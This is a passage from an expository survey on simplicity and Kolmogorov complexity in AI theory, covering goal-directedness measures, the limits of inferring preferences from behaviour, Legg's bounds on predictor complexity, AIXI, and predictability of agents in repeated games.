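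Because the baseline is random behaviour, a high score doesn't rule out a simple reflex. In a long corridor, a robot that always moves left would get the maximum score for the goal of being as far left as possible. Orseau and colleagues' method would also credit the rule "move left".

MacDermott and colleagues also have to restrict the list of goals, because if the list is expressive enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest score for the goal of performing its own actions. They avoid this by defining goals over other things, such as the states of the world, and mention a penalty for complex goals as an alternative. In an experiment on a small grid, they made a goal easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true goal fell, because many more policies do well at an easy goal. When they used a neural network to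 find the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the system behaved as if its goal were to reach only the nearest target squares.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds a preference for simple goals into its measure of goal-directedness. One version generates some policies from reward functions that give reward in only a few places, and other policies from reward functions drawn at random. A policy counts as more goal-directed if the first procedure is more likely than the second to produce it.

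Other researchers doubt that any such measure can be objective. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Usually there are many, partly because their framework lets the observer choose both the system's goal and its beliefs about its environment. In related work, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal workings are consistent with rational beliefs and choices, rather than comparing predictions. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the reference frame we choose.

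Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add the problem of how much detail a goal should include. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Description length gives a partial answer, because extra detail takes bits to state and should be included only if it helps predict something. But if we have only seen the mouse with one piece of cheese, which goal is shortest depends on the code we use to describe goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures the fit between a formal model and a system. Orseau and colleagues present their own probability in the same way and call it subjective.

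### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Suppose we have decided that a person is an agent and want to help them get what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Most assume that people choose the best action, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a task will take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether a preference for simple explanations could separate a person's wishes from their mistakes.

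"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. To make inferring R as easy as possible, the paper assumes that we already know π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

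Every reward function fits a policy π, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Without any assumptions about the planner, acting on a guess about the reward is therefore risky. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but three pairs that explain nothing are among the simplest:

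- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that follows π, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action that follows π, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can construct each of these three pairs from π, so they are only slightly more complex than π. No pair that fits π can be much simpler than π, because we can calculate π by applying the planner to the reward function. Both claims assume a language in which these operations are short. Like any statement about K, they depend on the choice of machine, and we could design one on which the correct pair takes 1 bit.

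The same trick works on a sensible pair. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

We can explain a chess player's moves by saying that the player wants to win and looks for good moves. We can explain them equally well by saying that the player wants to lose but always looks for the moves that are worst for that goal. The two explanations predict the same moves in every possible game, and their lengths differ only by the few bits needed for two minus signs, which reverse the goal and the way the player chooses moves. But an assistant that believed the second explanation would help the player lose.

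Counting running time doesn't solve the problem. A planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as π, so that pair also does well under Levin's Kt. The other two pairs do too, if the planner can read the reward function's code. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs above, but we could still meet the requirement by dividing the situations into two groups and putting the complexity in the planner for one group and in the reward function for the other.

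### Is the true explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable pair is much more complex than the three empty ones. A reasonable pair contains information about how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. For instance, people pay more or less for chocolate or wine after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect is stronger for some goods than for others. A reasonable pair would have to specify exactly how much of each price is a mistake. In the empty pairs, this information is trivial, since every action is either perfect or as bad as possible.

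They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. A particular division of behaviour into wishes and mistakes therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour itself.

A reasonable pair may be very complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so this part of the argument holds only if the pair is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people really do act by planning towards goals in a biased way, that program might contain the true planner and the true reward function. The empty pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would have to include that program and add something to it.

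Defenders of this reply also point out that the argument seems to prove too much, since it would apply to physics as well. We could explain the history of the universe by putting every event into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. However, physical theories that agree about every possible experiment are equally useful for predicting the results, while two explanations of a person can lead an assistant to do opposite things even if they agree about everything the person would do.

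The conjecture remains unproved, and the shortest program for human behaviour may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. The reply also doesn't affect the reversed pair, which is only a few bits longer than the true pair even if the true pair is the simplest of all. If the difference is 5 bits, a prior based on K gives the reverse about 1/32 of the weight of the original, and no observation of behaviour can change that ratio. On a machine where minimising is easier to express than maximising, the reverse could be simpler.

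MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same symmetry. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, just like one that always runs towards it. The score measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is accidental. They note that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, but this works only if we assume agents are generally good at getting what they want.

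### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about wishes and rationality that they don't learn from observation alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions would help. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because a reversed planner can also plan the same way in every task, so they added either the assumption that the person is close to optimal or a set of tasks in which the person's rewards are known.

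Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in some other way. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, which built in the assumption that demonstrators are near-optimal. The network then learned both how the demonstrators planned and what the rewards were from 8,000 demonstrations. Finally, the researchers measured how much actual reward an ideal planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards.

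Acting on the inferred rewards earned, on average, 86.4% of the maximum with the near-optimal start and 2.6% without it. Yet the network without this start better predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the other network. So even in a simple simulation, better prediction doesn't mean a better account of what someone wants.

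A neural network that learned the planner from tasks with known rewards recovered rewards worth 89.5% of the maximum, compared with 79.7% when assuming random noise and 67.0% when assuming perfect choices. But the network only approximated planning, so for an optimal demonstrator it recovered 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner.

A detailed assumption about someone's biases can help more, but it can also do more harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. But an observer with the right model of the bias can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. For example, a perfect planner who walks straight to the largest reward shows little about the smaller ones, while someone who gives in to temptation on the way shows which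 smaller rewards tempt them.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if we know how an agent plans and that it chooses better actions more often, we can recover its rewards only up to a "potential". A potential assigns each state a number, which is added to the agent's reward when it enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, with an adjustment for any discounting of later rewards. Adding a potential changes the rewards but not the agent's behaviour. It also leaves the best policy unchanged in the same surroundings, so the uncertainty does no harm there.

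The agent may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents whose average regret shrinks to zero. In general, we can learn only the preferred action in each state from their behaviour, not how the other actions compare. We can estimate the rewards if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected reward. But such an agent must know its expected rewards exactly, which people don't. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models either.

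Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that beats almost anything Bob could hold, although Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls the bet, either because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and thinks from his confidence that he will. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone reading the code could tell which Alice wants the money, provided the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, but a human brain has no such labels.

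## How complex must a good predictor be?

Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex. The theorem depends on the hardest sequences at each level of complexity, and a predictor can be far simpler than many of the sequences it learns. This weakens the argument, which people sometimes base on the theorem, that capable AI systems have to be complicated.

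Since no program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether some short program could at least learn every fairly simple sequence. In Legg's version, a predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, without giving a probability. It must produce a guess for every possible input. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one. Predictors have unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out forever.

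### Simple predictors of complex sequences

Suppose a sequence consists of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros. Its complexity is about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes on the coin flips and then predicts every later term correctly.

The complex part of the sequence ends in this example, but it doesn't have to for a simple predictor to succeed. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, shows this with a predictor for sequences that eventually repeat. The predictor tries pairs of numbers (a, b), smallest first, until it finds one for which the data consist of any a bits followed by a repeating block of b bits. It then predicts that the block will keep repeating. If the sequence is a million coin flips repeated forever, the predictor finds the right block soon after the second copy begins, because the wrong pairs no longer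 fit the data. However many bits we cut off the front of this sequence, the rest still has a complexity of nearly a million. The same short program would also learn a repeating block of a billion bits.

More sophisticated predictors of this kind can learn any primitive recursive sequence, such as the digits of pi. A sequence is primitive recursive if a program can generate it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

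### A sequence that defeats the predictor

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, as Putnam's argument showed. Legg's version also keeps track of complexity. Given a predictor p, we write a program that repeatedly runs p on the bits so far and outputs the opposite of its guess, so p is wrong at every step. The program needs only the code of p and some fixed code for flipping the guesses, so the sequence ω that it generates satisfies

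K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

If the flipping code takes 100 bits, a predictor with a complexity of 5,000 bits is always wrong on some sequence with a complexity of at most 5,100 bits.

If we try this on the predictor for repeating sequences, and let it guess 0 when no pair fits, the resulting sequence begins 1100111. The sequence never settles into a repeating block, because the predictor would then learn it. Guessing at random doesn't help a predictor much, because the program can output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, as in Putnam's construction.

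Now suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the flipped sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. But it is also at most K(p) + c. It follows that

K(p) > n − c.

If the flipping code is 100 bits long, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 must have a complexity of more than 9,900.

Legg also shows how to build a predictor that is only slightly more complex than this minimum. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that never stop writing. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. Programs that halt or get stuck write only finitely many bits, so once k is large enough, the h programs that get this far are exactly the ones that never stop writing. The predictor then finds the first of these programs whose output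 matches the data and predicts that program's next bit. For n = 10,000, storing h takes about 10,028 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in the number h, which sets how long it waits for slow programs. A commenter on the forum post *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes a similar method that stores some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. On average, each extra binary digit halves the total weight of the programs that the method stops too early.

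### Sequences that require a large predictor

Legg also defines a measure of a sequence's complexity as the length of the smallest predictor that learns it. This exceeds K by at most a constant, because we can turn any program that generates the sequence into a predictor that counts the bits seen so far and outputs the next one. It can also be far lower than K. For a million coin flips repeated forever, K is about a million bits, but a short predictor that learns every repeating sequence also learns this one.

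Legg proves that a single sequence, rather than a different one for each predictor, can defeat all predictors shorter than n bits, although the sequence's K exceeds n by only a logarithmic term. The proof combines the short predictors into one. The combined predictor stores the number of valid predictors shorter than n bits, so it can identify them by running all short programs in parallel. At each step it copies the guess of the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far.

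We then flip the combined predictor's guesses to get the sequence, so at every step the short predictor in the lead makes a mistake. Suppose one short predictor made only ten mistakes. No predictor could then be in the lead with more than ten mistakes, so each could lead at most 11 times. Since there are finitely many short predictors, the sequence would have to end, but it never does. The same argument works for any finite number of mistakes, so every short predictor makes infinitely many.

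Such sequences are extremely slow to compute. To prove this, Legg describes another fixed predictor. After seeing n bits, it goes through a list of all programs of at most n bits and runs each for 2^(n+1) steps. It then finds the first program whose output matches the data and includes a next bit, and predicts that bit. Suppose a program writes the nth bit of a sequence within 2^n steps for every n beyond some point. Eventually, the predictor always has a correct program to use, and any incorrect programs earlier on the list stop matching the data. The predictor therefore learns the sequence.

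One short program can thus learn every sequence generated at a practical speed. Even a computer that takes 10²⁰ steps per bit is within the limit of 2ⁿ steps from about the 75th bit onwards. We can replace 2ⁿ with any faster-growing limit that a program can calculate, and the predictor grows only by the bits needed to describe the new limit. So if a sequence's smallest predictor is 10,000 bits long, the program that generates it must infinitely often exceed every limit whose description is much shorter than that.

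However, the short predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Legg concludes that a more realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps consider how quickly a predictor learns, which is much harder to analyse.

The lower bound still holds if the complexity measure includes running time or memory, because flipping a bit takes very little of either. But a predictor can then satisfy the bound by running for a long time, even if its program is short.

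### What can we prove about powerful predictors?

Legg also proves that for any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a threshold m above which the system cannot verify these predictors. For every n above m, some programs learn all sequences of complexity up to n, but the system cannot prove this of any particular program.

The argument resembles Chaitin's. If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n, we could write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one for a given n, then outputs the predictor that the proof is about. The program needs the rules of the formal system, some fixed code and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n bits. But the predictor it outputs must have a complexity of about n or more, which is impossible when n is large enough.

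Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. The threshold depends on the complexity of the axioms. If the axioms of set theory took 5,000 bits, as in Bédard's illustration, this argument would give a threshold slightly above 5,000.

Legg concludes that we cannot discover extremely powerful predictors through mathematics, so developing them must become mainly experimental. This is somewhat stronger than what the theorem proves. We already know how to write such a predictor except for the number h, and we can prove that it works if h is correct. But we can't prove that a particular value of h is correct without adding more information to the axioms.

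The theorem also does not prevent us from proving other things about complex predictors. For example, the regret bound for mixtures holds no matter how complex the predictors in the mixture are.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Agents have to choose actions as well as make predictions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, and its total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's score is

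Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ,

where π is the agent's policy and V(π, μ) is the total reward that it can expect in μ.

The weights depend on the simplicity of the environments, not of the agent. Only the agent's behaviour affects its score, so a short program and an enormous lookup table get the same score if they have the same policy. Legg accepts this result because the measure is meant to compare what agents can do.

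A complex agent can therefore score lower than a simple one. Legg and Hutter compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a basic learning agent. The basic agent records the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Deep Blue plays chess far better, but it can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments, so its score is lower.

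The basic agent also misses some simple patterns. In one environment, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from the previous one. The basic agent can't learn to alternate because it ignores its previous action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent has to look two steps ahead to choose it.

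These improvements raise an agent's score without adding much to its code. A program that takes its memory length as a setting needs only about log d bits to specify a memory of d steps. Most of the growth is in the table of statistics that the agent fills in as it learns.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step, it weights every computable environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ would have produced the observations and rewards so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for its later choices.

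Suppose only two environments are possible. The first has a complexity of 10 and rewards pulling the left lever. The second has a complexity of 12 and rewards pulling the right lever. The first has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and pulls the left lever. If AIXI gets no reward, it rules out the first environment and pulls the right lever from then on.

AIXI has a short definition, but no program can compute it, so it isn't an exception to Legg's bound. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Its code can be short, since it consists of fixed instructions and the two limits, but the bound applies to it, so it must fail on some sequences only slightly more complex than itself. According to Legg, it would also need "impossibly vast computational resources". Jan Poland and Hutter built a much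 more limited version that could run on a real computer. It looked up to eight rounds ahead and learned simple strategies for two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves.

The measure is also uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg suggests testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that includes running time, such as Levin's Kt.

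Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to favour simple environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the choice of universal machine, but expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter later showed that a badly chosen machine can put almost any agent near the top.

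### How far the bound applies to agents

Legg argues that the bound also applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. We can make this precise by turning each sequence into an environment that rewards the agent for guessing the next bit correctly and then reveals that bit. The environment is only slightly more complex than the sequence. An agent that eventually acts perfectly in every environment of complexity up to n can therefore learn every sequence of complexity up to about n, so its own complexity must be about n or more. The flipped sequence corresponds to an opponent that uses the agent's code to make every guess wrong.

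But an agent doesn't need to be complex to succeed in a particular complex environment, as Hernández-Orallo's copying task showed. Legg and Hutter give an even simpler case, in which a very complex environment always gives the maximum reward. Doing nothing is a perfect policy there, even if the agent can't predict its next observation.

A high intelligence score also doesn't require success in every environment up to some level of complexity. Failing completely in one environment with a complexity of 1,000 reduces an agent's score by at most 2^(−1,000).

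Computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. Since the total reward is limited, rewards after a late enough step contribute almost nothing to the score. A finite table of AIXI's choices up to that step would therefore do almost as well as AIXI. A program can store this table, although we have no general way to calculate its entries.

### Does capable AI have to be inscrutable?

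The bound in Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that are practically impossible to compute. The predictor for repeating sequences is short but can learn sequences of any complexity. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a computable learner must be as complex as the data it predicts, though some people read it that way and conclude that AI systems will inevitably become harder to understand as they become more capable.

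The bound also doesn't explain why large language models contain so much information. Legg notes that the extra complexity needed for the hardest sequences must be information that a predictor can't learn by observing them. In the predictor we built, that information was the number h. By contrast, a language model can learn from its training data that Paris is in France, so its designers don't have to put this fact in the code.

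A short program can take in a lot of information in this way. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) construct a program of fixed length for each statistical model that meets certain computability and smoothness conditions. The program divides the possible parameter values into finer and finer cells as the data grow. Given random bits, it generates any dataset with a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian probability under that model. Using it as a predictor therefore adds at most 2.4 bits to the total log loss compared with exact Bayesian prediction, however much data there is.

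*Glass box learners want to be black box* applies the same distinction to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained model is highly complicated. The post compares Solomonoff induction with the trained model's ability to learn from the text it is given, rather than with the training algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues also see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If we apply Legg's bound to the trained model, we must count the information in its weights, so a short training program doesn't make the model simple.

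However, a model can exceed the minimum complexity set by Legg's bound and still be useless, for instance if its weights are chosen at random.

A stronger reason to expect complicated AI systems is that real computers have limited time. The short predictor that learns every practical sequence is far too slow to use, while a trained network can answer quickly because much of the computation was done during training. But Legg's theorems allow unlimited time, so they don't establish how large a fast predictor has to be.

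Learners may also predict better if they keep track of many hypotheses at once, which could make them harder to understand. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares two Bayesian learners. One averages the predictions of all hypotheses, and the other uses only the most probable one. If the true source has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the first learner's total expected error, measured by a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities, is at most about 14. The bound for the second learner is about 22 million. The second learner often does far better than this bound, so the comparison doesn't prove that predicting well requires many hypotheses.

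A predictor that has to be complex might still be easy to understand. The one that stores h consists of a short procedure and a very long number. We can understand exactly how it works, although we can't check that the number is correct. But a very short rule can produce results that are hard to predict, as rule 30 did in Finzi and colleagues' experiments.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* suggests that a short, elegant learning program would eventually modify itself into something that looks like noise, because fully compressed data look random. This is a conjecture about highly optimised programs, and it doesn't follow from Legg's bound. The post concludes that starting with a short program may not make an AI system any safer. It adds that a deeper understanding of intelligence should still help, because designers could then choose more wisely what the system optimises.

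## Are simple agents easier for others to predict and exploit?

If a deterministic agent's policy has a complexity of K bits, an ideal observer mispredicts its actions at most K times. Simple agents are therefore easy to predict in principle. But a complex agent isn't always hard to predict, and a very simple one can be unpredictable if it chooses its actions at random. Being predictable can also help an agent, because others may cooperate with it only if they know how it will respond.

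### At most one mistake per bit

Suppose an observer sees everything the agent sees and predicts each of its actions. The observer starts with a list of every program that could be the agent's policy, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). Before each action, it separately adds up the weights of the programs that output cooperation and those that output defection, then predicts the action with the larger total. After the action, it discards every program that output a different action or none.

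By the Kraft inequality, the total weight is at most 1 at the start. If the observer predicts cooperation and the agent defects, only the programs that predicted defection remain, and they had at most half of the weight. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most 2^(−M). But the observer never discards the agent's own shortest program, so the total always stays at or above 2^(−K). It follows that

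2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−M), and so M ≤ K.

*Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) gives a version of this argument for predicting sequences. *An Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning* (Blum, 2020) describes the result as a limit of one mistake per bit of the target.

Each of the 32 memory-one strategies in the prisoner's dilemma takes 5 bits to state, so the observer makes at most 5 mistakes. Each mistake at least halves the list of possible strategies, so 5 mistakes reduce it from 32 to 1. The observer can be wrong at most once about the first move and at most once about the agent's response to each of the four possible previous rounds.

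This method fails if the agent sometimes departs from its strategy, because the observer discards the right strategy at the first exception. Blum's remedy is to halve a strategy's weight each time it is wrong instead. Each of the observer's mistakes then removes at least a quarter of the total weight. For our agent that copied its opponent with four exceptions in 200 rounds, the copying strategy ends with a weight of 2^(−5) × 2^(−4), or 2^(−9). The total can't fall below that, so the observer makes at most 21 mistakes.

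### What the observer can run and what it sees

Because of the halting problem, no computer can use the full list of programs. A real observer needs a list of programs it can run, or a method that detects only certain patterns.

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an efficient method for predicting repetitive sequences. It measures a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest straight-line program for it, which builds the sequence by joining pieces already built. For example, starting with "cooperate, defect" and doubling the sequence 19 times gives more than a million moves. If a sequence of n moves has a straight-line program of size m, Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes. On highly repetitive sequences, its running time grows only slightly faster than their length.

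An agent can be simple and still be unpredictable to observers with limited computing time. For example, an agent that plays the binary digits of pi has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but the predictor wouldn't be much use against it.

The observer also learns only about situations that arise. Suppose the agent copies its opponent, and the opponent always cooperates. After two rounds, eight of the 32 strategies still fit, and the observer makes no further mistakes. But four of those eight would respond to a defection by defecting, and the other four would keep cooperating. The observer can see which the agent does only if the opponent defects. That is risky, because one of the eight strategies never cooperates again after a defection.

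Complexity protects an agent from prediction only while the agent keeps meeting new situations. Suppose an agent chose its responses to 1,000 situations by tossing a coin for each and storing the results. Its policy has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. If every situation came up, an observer would make 500 wrong predictions on average, and none after that, because the stored responses don't change. If only ten of the situations ever came up, the observer would make at most ten mistakes.

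### Matching pennies against someone who has the code

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose our agent wins on a match, and its opponent has a copy of its code. If the agent is deterministic, the opponent can run the code on the rounds so far to predict the agent's next move, then show the opposite side, as in the bit-flipping proof. The opponent wins every round, however long the code is, provided it can run the code in time.

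Keeping the code secret doesn't protect the agent for long against an ideal opponent. The mistake bound limits the agent to K wins, so an agent with a complexity of 1,000 bits would win at most 1,000 rounds, even if the game went on forever.

The agent can protect itself with a fair coin that the opponent can't see. Its program is then "toss the coin and show the result", which is shorter than most deterministic strategies. The opponent can know this program and still win only half the rounds on average. The mistake bound doesn't apply, because the program doesn't contain the results of the tosses. If the coin landed on heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knew this could win 60% of the rounds by always showing tails.

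The agent needs a new random bit for every round. Suppose it instead starts a pseudo-random generator from a secret 100-bit number. An opponent who knows the generator has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences to consider, so an ideal opponent would make at most 100 mistakes. A real opponent can't test that many sequences, but the agent is safe only if the generator can't be predicted by a much faster method. *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games* (Neyman and Okada, 1999) studies how well players whose strategies contain a limited amount of randomness can do against an unrestricted opponent.

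### Can an agent be unpredictable without randomness?

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers the argument that a person's yes-or-no decisions must be either predictable using a universal prior or random in any meaningful sense. One reply is that the decisions could follow a deterministic rule that no program can compute, such as always doing the opposite of what the universal prior predicts.

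Hu (2008), in *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, develops a similar idea for infinitely repeated zero-sum games. Each player can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and perhaps more. The players use deterministic strategies and care about their long-run average payoff. Hu looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

If both players can compute the same things, matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Each player could switch to a program that predicts the other's moves and beats them, but they can't both win every round. According to *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies* (Hu, 2014), if one player is sufficiently more complex than the other, there is an equilibrium in which the more complex player fully exploits the other.

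Neither player can exploit the other if each can compute a sequence that is incompressible for the other. A sequence is incompressible for a player if no description method available to that player can shorten an initial segment of it by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the segment is. Each player can then play a sequence that the other can't predict. In matching pennies, both win half the rounds in the long run, as they would by tossing coins.

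A sequence of moves can fail some tests of randomness and still be safe from exploitation. Hu describes one in which heads make up at least half of the moves so far at every point, which would almost never happen with a fair coin. An opponent still can't profit, because heads come up half the time in the long run in the rounds it picks out in advance, whatever computable rule it uses to pick them. Economists have tested tennis serves and penalty kicks for randomness, and Hu argues that failing some of these tests doesn't show that a player could do better.

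Hu's result needs sequences that no ordinary computer can produce. Any computable sequence has a finite K, so by the mistake bound an ideal opponent would eventually predict it. Hu also notes that a version for finite games would depend on the choice of machine.

### Opponents with limited memory

Game theorists more often limit memory by requiring players to use finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, each with an action and the state that follows each possible move by the opponent. An agent that always cooperates needs one state, one that copies its opponent needs two, and one that punishes each defection for three rounds needs four. *On Kolmogorov complexity and the costs of carrying out strategies* proposes a measure of strategic complexity that includes many such measures as special cases.

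An agent can need far more states than its opponent to exploit it. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proved that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the advantage of a polynomially larger automaton disappears as both automata grow. According to *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2010), an opponent of a k-state automaton needs close to nᵏ states, where n is the number of actions, before it can do as well as if it knew each move in advance. In matching pennies against a 100-state agent, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ states.

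Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, explains how the smaller player protects itself. Before the game, it picks a random sequence of 100 moves, which it then repeats forever. An opponent with a million states can start each repetition in only a million ways. From any one starting state, its chance of predicting many more than half of the 100 moves is tiny. That chance shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer, so an opponent whose number of states is only polynomial in the sequence's length is unlikely to have any starting state from which it predicts well.

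This is compatible with the mistake bound. An ordinary program could record the first 100 moves and then predict the rest perfectly, but a memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, so the equivalent automaton needs at least that many states. Any modern computer has far more than 100 bits of memory, so Ben-Porath's theorem gives an agent little protection against a real computer unless the agent's sequence is very long.

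Greater complexity can protect a deterministic agent that is much larger than its opponent, even if the agent only repeats a fixed sequence of moves. Neyman proves that some repeating sequence of n moves is nearly safe against every automaton with m states, provided n is much larger than m log m, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the automaton. An automaton with 100 states and two actions takes about 1,400 bits to describe, so the sequence would have to be much longer than 1,400 moves.

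### How limits on complexity affect cooperation

Limited memory can also help players cooperate. Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly 1,000 rounds. Both should defect in the last round, because they can't be punished afterward. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 999 either, and so on back to the first round. Without limits on strategies, every equilibrium leads to defection throughout.

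An automaton that cooperates for 999 rounds and then defects needs 1,000 states to count the rounds. A player with fewer states can't wait until the last round to defect. Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive even when the automata have many more states than there are rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits on states are between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which players choose their automata at random and both get payoffs within 1/k of what they would get from full cooperation. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to cases where only one of the limits is polynomial or subexponential in T. If both players can have exponentially many states, the equilibria are the same as without any limit.

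The result depends on measuring complexity by the number of states. "Copy the opponent, but defect in round 1,000" needs about 2,000 states, because the automaton must track both the round and the opponent's last move. Yet its program is only slightly longer than the program for copying, since stating the number 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A limit on program length would therefore do little to prevent a last-round defection.

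Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that a preference for simplicity can also undermine cooperation. The game has no last round, and each player wants the highest average payoff. Among automata that earn the same average, each player prefers the one with the fewest states. Players can switch automata at any time. Each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1.

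Suppose both players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move. Neither ever uses the state that defects, so each can save a state by always cooperating. But once one player always cooperates, the other can gain by always defecting. Rubinstein proves that full cooperation can't last under these assumptions.

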